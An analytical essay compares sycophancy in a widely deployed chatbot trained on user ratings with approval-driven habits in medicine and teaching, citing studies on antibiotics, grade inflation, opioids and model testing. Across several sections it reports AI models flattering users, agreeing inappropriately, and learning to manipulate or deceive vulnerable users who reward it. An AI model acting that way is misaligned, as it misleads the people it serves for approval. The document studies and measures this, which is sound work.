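# Approval pressure on one deployed AI model compared with a profession of many practitioners

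## The two systems being compared

Approval pressure is any arrangement that rewards a person or an AI model for good ratings from the people they serve. Doctors, teachers and service staff work under it when an employer ties pay or promotion to satisfaction scores. A chatbot, a language model that answers people in conversation, is under it when its developer uses its users' ratings to train it.

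Two ordinary requests show how approval pressure works. A patient with a cold asks a doctor for an antibiotic, which can cause side effects but won't cure the cold, because antibiotics don't work against viruses. A user asks a chatbot to confirm that putting all their savings into a friend's restaurant is a sound plan, which it isn't. In both cases, saying yes will probably earn a better rating than saying no. The patient fills in the survey and the user presses the thumbs-up button before either can find out whether the answer helped or harmed them.

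Many doctors refuse the antibiotic anyway. Others give in, some only late on a Friday, so the same patient would get different answers in different surgeries. The chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, and all of them get answers from the same learned behaviour. The question is whether a habit of pleasing does more harm, spreads faster or stays hidden longer in one widely used model than in a profession of many practitioners.

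### How ratings shape a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers set the weights in stages, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes those used by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, the stage that can use ratings.

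In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a prompt and has it produce responses. Reward signals, which are measures of how good a response is, then score each one. OpenAI's list of signals includes whether the answer is correct, whether it is helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The training program then adjusts the weights a little to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. The process repeats with other prompts.

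A good deal depends on how much each signal counts. In the simplest arrangement the total reward is a weighted average. Take two signals, an expert check of quality and a prediction of the user's rating, and let *w* be the share that the user's rating gets:

reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × user rating

In an invented example, the honest answer to the savings question scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 from the user, while the agreeable answer scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 from the user. With *w* at 0.2, the honest answer earns 0.72 and the agreeable one 0.58, so training makes honesty more likely. With *w* at 0.5, the totals are 0.60 and 0.70, so training makes agreeableness more likely. The two answers tie at *w* = 0.375. Raising *w* is enough to reverse the effect of training, even though nobody asked for flattery and the quality check favoured honesty throughout.

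Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to its GPT‑4o model. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. That supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much the user ratings contributed.

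Approval can also act after training. Before a release, OpenAI tries a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired responses and their patterns of use. A candidate that pleases people is therefore more likely to be released. This adds to any advantage that pleasing responses had during training.

### Policies, versions and copies

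Training produces a policy, the learned rule by which a model turns an input into a response. For a given input, the model assigns a probability to each possible response, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two people who type the same question may therefore get different responses, but the probabilities are the same for both. If the policy endorses a certain kind of bad plan 70% of the time, everyone who describes that plan in the same terms has a 70% chance of seeing it endorsed.

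A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, which the developer replaces as a whole when it releases an update. The developer runs many copies of the version on many machines to serve millions of people at once. Each copy loads the same weights, which hold the policy, so all the copies share the same policy. Experience doesn't make them diverge the way it does doctors after medical school, because the weights stay fixed while the version is in service. The same policy can still produce quite different behaviour for different people because the input can vary. For example, a business may add its own instructions, and a chatbot may store notes about a user and read them back in later conversations.

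Ratings also affect the two systems differently. A patient's bad review applies to one doctor, who may or may not change in response. A user's thumbs-down is combined with ratings from many other users, and the next round of training uses them to change a policy that everyone will share. Someone who never rates anything, and who would have preferred the honest answer, still gets the policy that other people's ratings helped produce.

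### What counts as a pleasing habit

An approval-winning habit is a recurring behaviour that raises ratings without serving the rater better, and that may harm them. Examples include doctors prescribing antibiotics on request and teachers inflating grades. In AI models, this habit is called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what the facts or their interests support. It covers more than compliments. OpenAI found that the model in the withdrawn update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

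Much of what raises ratings is good service. A doctor who listens well will score better than one who doesn't, and should. A rating alone can't show whether approval was deserved, so an assessor needs another standard. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers one in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out its intentions for the models' values and behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should avoid sycophancy and avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in the person's real interest. It describes acceptable reliance as the kind that a person "would endorse on reflection". The same test works for the antibiotic. A patient who understood that the drug could not help would be unlikely to thank the doctor for it, whatever rating they gave on the day.

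### How Claude's position differs from a person's

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September. It would take about 12 million doctors, each seeing 100 patients a week, to reach as many people in a week. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* put the number at 900 million in late February. By early December, ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by the Chinese outlet DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

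These figures count the users of a company's products. OpenAI offers more than one model, so any single version has fewer users than the total, and an assessor needs the figure for the version in question. A single version can still receive many requests of a rare kind. If a version has 100 million weekly users and one in 1,000 brings it a plan as bad as the restaurant, it gets 100,000 such requests a week.

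Anthropic's constitution (Askell et al.) treats this kind of reach as a reason for Claude to behave differently from a person. It describes Claude as being in an "unusually repeated game" because Claude interacts with so many people. In game theory, a repeated game is one in which the same players meet many times, so a move now affects how others respond later. A doctor's white lie usually has no effect outside the consulting room, but a lie from Claude that looks kind in one conversation can damage trust in Claude in all the others. This is part of why the constitution holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people hold themselves.

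The argument gives a developer a long-run reason to resist sycophancy, but training may not reflect that reason. A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation records how the user felt about the answer. The loss of trust comes months later, and the user may never trace it back to the answer. A reward signal made of such ratings therefore leaves out that loss.

Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, and to choose the response that would be best across all of them. They write that its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Their examples concern dangerous information, but the exercise applies equally well to the savings plan. Suppose 1,000 people send the same few lines about a friend's restaurant, and the plan is reasonable for 300 of them because of something the message leaves out, such as a large pension. Always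 saying yes would encourage 700 people in a mistake, while always saying no would discourage 300 from a sensible plan. Asking about the rest of their finances first would serve both groups better, though it may well win fewer thumbs-up than an immediate yes.

The constitution also warns that a nudge from Claude towards its own views could affect society far more than the same nudge from one individual, because Claude is talking with so many people at once. It adds that errors at Claude's scale "can compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct. Askell and colleagues make the point about errors to explain why Claude should be slow to take drastic action on its own, for instance on discovering a fraud. They don't apply it to flattery, but errors of any kind can be duplicated. The constitution states what Anthropic intends, and it says plainly that Claude may not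 always live up to it. It is good evidence of how Anthropic sees its model's position, but weak evidence of how the model behaves.

### Three claims, and what stands against them

The case for worrying more about the model than about the profession rests on three claims. An assessor can test each claim separately, and there is a serious objection to each.

**When one model adopts a bad habit, it fails everywhere at once.** If three doctors in ten prescribe antibiotics on request, a patient who meets one of them has a fair chance of better advice from the next. A user who asks the same version of a model again is consulting the same policy, so the second opinion adds little. But professions fail together too. Doctors study from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, and if every clinic in a country uses the same patient survey, it pushes all their doctors in the same direction.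 Switching to another company's chatbot may also help less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared more than 350 models, found that errors correlate even between models from different providers. Both systems therefore have correlated failures, meaning failures that tend to happen together, and the claim depends on how much the degree of correlation differs between them.

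A habit spreads among doctors through training, imitation and changes in incentives, and many doctors never adopt it. A habit in a new model version reaches users as fast as the developer chooses to roll that version out, and most users did nothing to choose it. The developer can also restore the previous version for everyone, whereas no one can recall a habit from a profession. The harm from a fast-spreading habit will depend heavily on how long it takes someone to notice it.

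Uniformity changes how people can find a habit. A doctor who prescribes twice as many antibiotics as the colleague next door stands out, and the colleague's otherwise similar patients show what would have happened without the habit. When everyone uses the same version of a model, there is no such comparison group, and a habit that affects every conversation can pass for the normal way a chatbot talks. But one system is far easier to inspect than thousands of practitioners. A tester can give the model a restaurant plan 10,000 times, change one detail at a time, and learn something that holds for every copy given the same input. Nobody can test a profession this way. However, the tester has to think of the restaurant plan first, whereas a comparison between practitioners can reveal a problem that nobody was looking for.

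The claims depend on one another, which suggests an order for assessing a deployed model. The assessor first measures how uniform the model and the profession each are, because the profession may be more uniform than it looks and the model less. That measurement helps the assessor estimate the harm from correlated failure, which depends partly on how many people a habit harms at once. The assessor then considers how fast a habit spreads and how fast it can be withdrawn, followed by how it would be detected, since detection largely determines how long the harm continues before anyone starts a withdrawal. Only then can the assessor judge how much the available limits, such as a slower release or a choice of different models, would reduce the damage.

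## Estimating how much practitioners differ and how slowly they change

Records of what doctors and teachers do are better evidence that they vary a great deal than that they change slowly. Practitioners who see similar patients can differ severalfold, but many adapt within a year when their surroundings change. A pressure that acts on all of them can move a profession in one direction for decades.

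### Measuring the differences

Suppose five doctors each see many patients with colds and prescribe antibiotics to 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% of them. What a patient gets depends partly on which doctor they see. It also depends on the patient, since even the strictest of the five prescribes to one in five. The intraclass correlation is the share of all the variation that lies between practitioners rather than within each one's own cases. For a yes-or-no decision, and doctors with equal numbers of patients, the formula is:

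intraclass correlation = variance of the doctors' rates ÷ (average rate × (1 − average rate))

The doctors' average prescribing rate is 50%. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that rate, is 0.045. Dividing it by 0.5 × 0.5 gives 0.18, so only 18% of the variation lies between doctors, even though the most generous doctor prescribes four times as often as the strictest.

The same number is the correlation between two patients of one doctor. If one patient gets an antibiotic, that doctor's next patient has a 59% chance of getting one, compared with 50% for a patient who picks one of the five doctors at random. Even a correlation this small can substantially increase the risk of very large total harm when each doctor sees thousands of people.

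An intraclass correlation of 1 would mean that some doctors always prescribe and the rest never do. A correlation of 0 would mean that all the doctors prescribe at the same rate, whether or not that rate is good. For example, five doctors who each give antibiotics to 90% of patients with colds have an intraclass correlation of 0, and a patient gains nothing by switching between them. An assessor therefore also needs the average rate.

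Chance can make doctors look more different than they are. Two doctors who both prescribe half the time will often record rates 15 percentage points apart if each sees only 20 patients. *Inter-prescriber variability in the decision to prescribe antibiotics to febrile patients*, a study of primary care in Myanmar, included 16 prescribers who saw one patient each. Eleven of them had a prescribing rate of 0% and five had a rate of 100%, but one patient is too few to show a prescriber's habits. The study used a statistical model to separate chance from differences between prescribers, and estimated that 11% of the remaining variation lay between prescribers, with a plausible range of 5% to 23%. Even an 11% share can reflect substantial differences. If the typical prescriber in such a group gave antibiotics to half of all patients, a fairly generous one (one standard deviation above the middle)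 would give them to about 65%, and a fairly strict one (one standard deviation below) to about 35%.

### How far doctors differ over antibiotics

Studies of whole practices find low intraclass correlations but very wide ranges in prescribing rates. *Interpractice variability in antibiotic prescribing for acute respiratory tract infections*, a study of early-career general practitioners in Australia, reports an intraclass correlation between practices of 0.08 for respiratory infections, or 0.02 after adjustment for other differences. For bronchitis, the figures were 0.10 and 0.05. The paper also cites a large British study in which practices gave antibiotics to anywhere from 0% to 97% of adults with sore throats. Some of that range is probably due to chance in practices with few cases.

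A practice average can also hide disagreement among the doctors inside it. Barbara Jones and colleagues looked at 480,875 visits for colds, bronchitis and similar infections in the US Veterans Affairs health system, and analysed 2,594 providers who had each treated at least 100 such patients. Individual providers' habits accounted for 59% of the variation in how often they prescribed antibiotics, according to *Antibiotic Prescription Variation Down to Individuals*, a trade-press account of the study. Differences between clinics accounted for 28% and differences between hospital centres for 13%. Because these shares add up to 100%, they leave out the variation among each provider's own patients, so the 59% is not an intraclass correlation.

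Jones and colleagues excluded patients whose other conditions justified an antibiotic. AJMC's *Study Indicates Overuse of Antibiotics in the VA* reported that one provider in ten still prescribed antibiotics to at least 95% of the remaining patients, which makes such a provider about as predictable as a machine when treating a cold.

Differences between practitioners partly persist from year to year. *Variations in antibiotic prescribing among village doctors in a rural region* covered 18 doctors in Shandong province, China. The share of patients with probably viral infections who were given antibiotics ranged from 33.1% to 88.0% across doctors. Doctors who prescribed more in 2015 tended to do so again in 2016 (correlation 0.65), but the typical doctor's rate still changed by about 13 percentage points.

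### Whether patients reward the prescription

This variation can count as a response to approval only if prescribing wins approval or doctors believe it does. There is stronger evidence that doctors believe it than that it is true. In interviews for *Integrating qualitative research methods into care improvement efforts*, physicians treating sinusitis named patients' expectations as the most important non-clinical reason for prescribing, and several linked prescribing to their satisfaction ratings.

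The evidence from patient ratings is mixed. In *Effects of patient beliefs regarding the need for antibiotics and prescribing outcomes*, Cziner, Park and colleagues (2023) studied 2,710 urgent-care visits and found that a prescription affected satisfaction only among patients with medium to high expectations of getting one. *Association of antibiotics with veteran visit satisfaction and antibiotic expectations* found no effect. Veterans who received an antibiotic gave an average score of 67.7 points and those who didn't gave 66.9, a difference well within the range of chance.

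*Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of patients with coughs in several countries, suggests how doctors could feel a pressure to prescribe that barely shows in the scores. The odds of a prescription were about twice as high for patients who expected or hoped for antibiotics, and 12 times as high when the clinician believed that the patient wanted them. Part of the second association may exist because clinicians who had prescribed decided afterwards that the patient must have wanted the drug. The clinicians correctly thought that nearly all the patients were satisfied, but did scarcely better than chance at identifying the few who weren't.

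Doctors can get into the habit of pleasing patients because they believe refusing requests will lower their ratings, even when it would not. Training a model on user ratings involves no such beliefs. An assessor studying practitioners therefore needs to find out both what the ratings reward and what practitioners think they reward.

### What happens when a doctor moves

A doctor's habits may come from training and temperament, or from the hospital where the doctor works. These influences are hard to separate in doctors who stay in one place. Molitor (2016), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, separated them by following heart specialists who moved.

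The study covered 19,945 US cardiologists and 669,397 heart attacks between 1998 and 2012. Molitor counted a treatment as aggressive if the patient had a cardiac catheterisation within two days of admission. A doctor threads a thin tube into the arteries of the heart, usually to locate a blockage. The more conservative approach is to give drugs first and wait. On average 43% of patients got the early procedure, and the rate varied widely among the 306 regions.

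The cardiologists included 3,089 who moved from one region to another. For each mover, Molitor subtracted the old region's rate from the new region's, leaving out the mover's own patients. He then compared cardiologists who had started in the same region and moved to different ones, year by year, from eight years before the move to about eight years after. He assigned each patient to the first cardiologist who saw them, which limited the risk that doctors were choosing their cases, because the first cardiologist to see a patient in an emergency is typically whoever is on call.

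Before the move, cardiologists who later moved to aggressive regions practised much like those who later moved to conservative ones. In the first year after the move, their rates changed by about two-thirds of the difference between the regions, and then stayed level. A cardiologist who moved from a region at 40% to one at 55% would go up by about 10 points in that year and stay there. In the version published in 2018, Molitor gives a range of 60% to 80% of the difference.

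Cardiologists late in their careers adapted about as much as younger ones, which counts against the idea that practitioners learn a style in training and unlearn it gradually. When Molitor compared hospitals instead of regions, however, doctors who moved to a less aggressive hospital kept more of their old style than doctors who moved to a more aggressive one. If habits of pleasing people behave the same way, doctors will pick them up more readily than they drop them.

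Molitor's result is compatible with the finding that individual providers account for most of the variation in antibiotic prescribing, because the two concern different gaps. Molitor explains why regions differ from one another, while Jones and colleagues mostly measured differences between individual providers, including those who share a clinic. A doctor can adapt to a new hospital and still prescribe more than a colleague there. The cardiologists are also an imperfect proxy for practitioners under approval pressure, because a patient having a heart attack can hardly press for a favourite treatment. Molitor's study is therefore good evidence that established doctors can change quickly, but weaker evidence of how quickly they would change to win approval.

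### How a habit gains ground

If individuals can change within a year, a profession's slowness must come mainly from the time its surroundings take to change. To model the pace, let *P* be the number of practitioners with a pleasing habit and *N* the number without it. Colleagues may copy the habit, practitioners with poor ratings may leave, and those with good ratings may earn more. Suppose that, as a result, *P* grows by a proportion *a* each year and *N* by a proportion *b*. The habit's yearly advantage is then *s* = *a* − *b*.

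The ratio of *P* to *N* is the odds of the habit. At 5% of the profession the odds are 1 to 19, and at 50% they are 1 to 1. If *s* stays constant, the odds grow exponentially:

odds after *t* years = starting odds × exp(*s* × *t*)

The time a given rise takes is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds divided by *s*. Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, so it takes ln(19)/*s*, or about 2.94/*s*, years. That is about 29 years if *s* is 0.1 and about 10 years if *s* is 0.3.

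The result is an S-shaped (logistic) curve. At any moment the share *p* rises by about *s* × *p* × (1 − *p*) a year. With *s* at 0.1, a habit that starts at 5% gains only half a percentage point in its first year and covers only about 12% of the profession after a decade. At 50% it gains 2.5 points a year. A habit can therefore spread through a profession for a long time before anyone notices much of a trend.

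The model treats each practitioner as either having the habit or not, and assumes that it passes from some to others. But a profession can follow the same curve without anyone copying anyone. If a new incentive makes every doctor a little more likely to say yes, a better description is:

log odds that doctor *i* says yes at time *t* = style of doctor *i* + shared pressure at time *t*

If the shared pressure on the five doctors from before rises by 1, their rates go from 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% to about 40%, 59%, 73%, 83% and 92%. The average rises from 50% to 70%, but the intraclass correlation only falls from 0.18 to about 0.16. Someone who measured only the differences between the doctors would almost entirely miss the rise in their rates.

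Heart attack treatment seems to have changed in this way. Among patients in Molitor's study, the national rate of early catheterisation rose from 34.0% in 1998 to 57.6% in 2012, while the gap between high and low regions stayed roughly the same. Better evidence or equipment could explain the rise, so it may not have been a mistake. The pattern still shows that practitioners can keep differing from one another while their practice shifts substantially in the same direction.

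An assessor can tell from individual records over several years, but not from the average alone, whether a habit is spreading from person to person or a shared pressure is acting on everyone. When a habit spreads by imitation, some practitioners change sharply and others not at all, whereas a shared pressure moves nearly everyone in the same direction.

### Grade inflation

US college teachers have been giving higher grades for most of the last century. Rojstaczer and Healy (2010), in *Grading in American Colleges and Universities*, collected long-run records from more than 80 US colleges and recent grades from more than 160. Average grades rose in the 1930s and 1940s, jumped in the 1960s, held steady or fell for about a decade, and began rising again in the 1980s. Overall, they rose about 0.1 points a decade after the 1960s on a four-point scale.

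A later paper by Rojstaczer and Healy tracked letter grades. A's had reached 43% of all grades, up 28 percentage points since 1960, according to KUNC's *Study* (2011). *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025), a report by the dean of undergraduate education, gives Harvard's share of A's as 24% in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. The share rose faster in Harvard's philosophy courses, from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% ten years later, with a few small dips (Rinard, 2026, *I Voted for the Cap on A's*).

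The spreading formula gives a value of *s* for each series from its first and last figures. Those figures are shares of grades or treatments, not of practitioners, so *s* here measures only how fast the shares drifted, whatever the cause.

| Practice | Change in share | Years | *s* per year | Years from 5% to 50% at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grades at US colleges (KUNC) | 15% to 43% | about 50 | 0.03 | about 100 |
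| Early catheterisation after a heart attack (Molitor) | 34.0% to 57.6% | 14 | 0.07 | 42 |
| A grades at Harvard (Claybaugh) | 24% to 60.2% | 20 | 0.08 | 38 |
| A grades in Harvard philosophy courses (Rinard) | 30% to 66% | 10 | 0.15 | 19 |

None of these professions changed at a rate near 0.3, so the ten-year scenario is faster than any of them. Smaller groups can drift faster. A single department changed about five times as fast as US colleges overall, whose average combines many places changing at different times.

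Teachers continued to grade differently from one another. Rojstaczer and Healy found that grades at different colleges had diverged over the preceding 40 years, with private colleges raising grades more than public ones. Science departments graded about 0.4 points lower than humanities departments, a gap that had lasted at least 40 years. Within each college, though, grades clustered near the top of the scale.

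Approval is one of several causes of rising grades. Rojstaczer and Healy call the spread of compulsory student evaluations "a likely influence" on the rise since the 1980s, but they don't test this, and grades were already rising in the 1930s. Claybaugh describes instructors competing for enrolments, students contesting their marks and a college that urged its faculty to be understanding. In 2008 Harvard also made student evaluations compulsory and more formal, and instructors came to worry that low scores would hurt their careers. Harvard's own analysis found that grades predicted those scores only weakly and that workload didn't predict them at all. The faculty believed otherwise and graded accordingly, much as doctors overestimate how much a refusal will hurt them.

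The belief may be partly right. When nearly all instructors give high grades, students have little strict grading to punish in their evaluations, so a weak correlation is poor evidence of what would happen to an instructor who graded more strictly than the rest. After Harvard's faculty began to grade more strictly in autumn 2025, some of them told the dean that their evaluation scores had fallen, according to ACTA (2026), a group that campaigns on university standards.

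Correction has been slow and often temporary. Yale circulated data about its grades, but the grades stayed high. Princeton and Wellesley capped the number of A's, and within ten years their faculties voted to lift the caps. At Harvard, the share of A's fell from 60.2% to 53.4% in the semester when Claybaugh published her report. By the spreading formula, that drop reversed more than three years of drift. Philosophy, however, gave more A's over that academic year than the year before.

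In May 2026, Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A's to 20% of each class plus four students. Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* traces the effort back to a review that the college's dean commissioned in May 2022. The cap takes effect in autumn 2027, more than five years after the dean commissioned that review. The chair of the committee that designed the cap called grade inflation a collective-action problem that everybody could see but nobody could fix alone. An instructor who grades strictly while others don't faces angry students and smaller classes without changing what an A means.

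### Opioid prescribing

Opioids are strong painkillers that can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. From the mid-1990s, manufacturers marketed them heavily to US doctors, and professional bodies urged doctors to treat pain more fully. Hospitals also began asking patients how well staff had controlled their pain. These pressures reached doctors across the country at around the same time.

Two sources together imply that the amount of opioids prescribed per person in the United States grew by more than 10% a year between 1999 and 2010. *Declining but Pronounced State-Level Disparities in Prescription Opioid Distribution* reports that the amount prescribed in 2015 was still almost three times that of 1999, even after falling for several years. *Vital Signs*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the amount as the equivalent of 782 milligrams of morphine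 per person in 2010 and 640 in 2015. The logistic model doesn't apply directly, because an amount per person has no ceiling at 100%.

Even while the national total was rising, doctors in different places prescribed very different amounts of opioids. Schieber, Guy and colleagues (2019), in *Trends and Patterns of Geographic Variation in Opioid Prescribing Practices by State*, compared states between 2006 and 2017 and found two- to threefold differences on five of their six measures. *Declining but Pronounced State-Level Disparities* found a fivefold gap between North Dakota and Rhode Island in the total amount distributed in 2016.

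The reversal took more than a decade. *Vital Signs* reports that doctors wrote 81.2 opioid prescriptions per 100 people in 2010, and that the rate stayed level until 2012 before falling to 70.6 in 2015. *Opioid Prescribing Patterns of Board-Certified Emergency Physicians Compared With Other Physicians* cites later CDC figures of 46.8 in 2019 and 37.5 in 2023. The rate therefore took at least nine years to halve from its peak.

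A small group can change much faster. *Temporal Factors Associated With Opioid Prescriptions for Patients With Pain Conditions* followed 12 physicians in one urban emergency department, all of whom cut their opioid prescribing between 2013 and 2017, by 44.7% to 61.9%. If the change had spread by imitation, some doctors would have lagged behind, at least for a while. This looks more like a shared pressure on doctors who were already fairly similar, though Barnett and colleagues found wide differences between emergency doctors elsewhere.

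Satisfaction scores are hard to blame for much of the rise in opioid prescribing. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to tie hospital payments to patient surveys in October 2012, when prescribing had already stopped growing. Doctors may have felt pressure from patients and employers well before then, and a patient in pain has a stronger claim on a doctor than one with a cold. But marketing and professional advice also encouraged prescribing throughout, and national totals don't show how much each factor contributed. The opioid case is therefore better evidence of how far a profession can move together than of the effect of ratings alone.

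### What variety slows and what it doesn't

Differences between practitioners slow the spread of a habit that has to pass from one person to another, because some people won't take it up. These differences offer much less protection when an employer, an insurer or a university changes the incentive for everyone, because each practitioner can then move a little from wherever they started without copying anybody. Molitor's study of cardiologists suggests that much of this movement could happen within a year of the change.

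The human baseline therefore depends on how widely practitioners share the incentive. If each hospital writes its own patient survey and gives it a different weight in pay, some doctors will feel strong pressure and others hardly any, and the habit will have to spread between them. If every hospital uses the same survey, the speeds in the table are a better starting point than a guess. The higher speeds apply to a single institution and the lower ones to a country.

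Ending the habit also takes a shared change, because any practitioner who stops alone bears the consequences personally. But since practitioners differ, people can still go to a different one. In the example of the five doctors, the strictest still refused about six patients in ten after the shared pressure rose.

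## Checking how uniform a deployed model really is

A patient whose doctor gives in too easily can look for a stricter one. A chatbot's users may have a similar option, depending on how much the answers available to them vary. Answers can differ between copies of the same version, between copies with different instructions or memories, between successive versions, and between rival companies' models, so the claim that users are dealing with "one model" needs checking at each of these four levels.

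### Copies of one version

A user who asks the same version again gets another draw from the same probabilities. This helps more if the model's repeated answers vary for every plan than if they are nearly always the same for most plans.

Suppose a version of the model endorses half of the bad business plans it sees. It may endorse each plan 50% of the time. A second answer will then contradict the first half the time, which at least warns the user that something is wrong. Or it may endorse half of the plans 95% of the time and the rest 5% of the time. The second answer will then match the first 90.5% of the time, and people with the favoured plans will usually be told yes twice. The average endorsement rate is the same in both cases, so a tester needs to send many plans and repeat each one several times to tell them apart.

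Developers can make a model's answers more varied by raising its temperature, a setting that gives unlikely responses a better chance. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* cites work by Wu and colleagues, who found that the code a single model wrote varied less than the code it had learned from, even after changes to the temperature or prompt. The problem was worse in models trained on human feedback.

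Replies can also differ in wording and still give the same advice. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. After ChatGPT's release, the programs became more alike in their wording but not, as far as Burtch could detect, in their approach to the problem. Burtch's explanation is that contestants choose the approach themselves and leave the details to the AI. Someone who asks whether to invest their savings in a restaurant is leaving the main decision to the model, so the finding gives little reason to expect varied advice in that case. To measure variety in advice, a tester should score whether each reply endorses the plan.

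### Instructions, memory and language

Besides a business's instructions and stored notes about the user, a personality setting such as ChatGPT's "Nerdy" style can change how a version answers.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how a user profile affects inappropriate agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that called for correction. They generated 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with an invented user, and sent them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user. Another model graded the replies, and its grades matched human judgements in about 92% of the cases the researchers checked.

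Adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect doesn't come simply from adding a description of a person. A long technical conversation before the message lowered the rate slightly, while conversations with personal content raised it by about 2 points, even when they were a different user's. When a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile added only 3.9 points.

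How users phrased their claims mattered more than the profile did. With no profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. These results show that a test with memory switched off, or with only polite and open-minded questions, can make a model look better than it is for many of its users. The figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the users were invented and the messages were meant to elicit agreement.

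The language of the conversation also matters. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* sampled 309,815 conversations in which people had brought Claude a subjective task, spread evenly over three models and 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values each response expressed. The study then combined values that tended to occur together into four scales, including one from deference to caution and another from warmth to rigour.

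Claude's responses leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian, even after the researchers allowed for the task, the topic and the user's values. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

The warm responses often affirmed the person's ideas and work, but warmth is not the same as sycophancy. Some of the difference between languages could also come from Claude labelling them differently, and the four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in values. The study is a good reason to test for sycophancy in several languages, but it doesn't show which language has the worst problem.

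### One rule that treats people differently

Suppose a model endorses bad plans at rates of 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% for users with five different profiles. The five doctors in the earlier example prescribed antibiotics at these same rates, so the intraclass correlation would also be the same. But a patient of the doctor who prescribes most often can switch to the one who prescribes least often, while a user with the 80% profile brings it to every copy of the model. That user has an 80% chance of having a bad plan endorsed in each new conversation until they delete the profile or turn it off.

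Two doctors can treat the same patient differently because they follow different rules. A model's behaviour can vary just as much from user to user, but the same rule produces the variation for everyone.

Training a model on user approval can teach it to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to behave harmfully towards users who would reward it and acceptably towards the rest, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. If a model failed all of those users and nobody else, its overall failure rate would be 2%, so a tester could easily miss the problem.

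Later work has found some of the conditions for targeted manipulation outside simulations, but not the manipulation itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied three datasets of human choices between AI responses, the kind developers use to train models. People preferred agreeable responses more strongly in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement. A model trained on such choices could learn to agree most with those users, and the 14 models did agree with them most. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these choices, so they haven't shown that the choices caused the models' behavior.

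### Versions under one name

A product can keep its name while the model behind it changes. It can also run on two versions of the model at once, for instance when OpenAI tests a new one on a small share of ChatGPT's users. Testers therefore need to record the exact version and date with their results.

Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and found that they differed much less from one another than each varied between conversations. On the scale from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference, Opus 4.6 averaged 0.09 towards deference, and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution. These averages imply that only about 3% of the variation was between models. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Sonnet 4.6 would be more deferential than a random one with Opus 4.7 about 61% of the time. A user could hardly notice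 this difference in a few conversations, but it is substantial over millions of them.

Versions can also differ because of small choices in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using another model to judge its answers, and varied the judge's instructions. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, one set of instructions emphasised the value and another emphasised its opposite. Some of the instructions emphasising a value had the judge reward agreement outright. With those for social harmony, the judge was to favour answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

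After 1,000 steps of training, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasising instructions and 36.9% with the opposing ones, and it was higher with the emphasising instructions for all 20 values. The researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect. With 20 values chosen at random, agreement was higher with the emphasising instructions for some values and lower for others.

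A new version can look less sycophantic merely because it is more confident. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions and inserted sentences such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how firmly a model held its own answer by its lead over the suggested one:

lead = ln(probability of the model's answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer)

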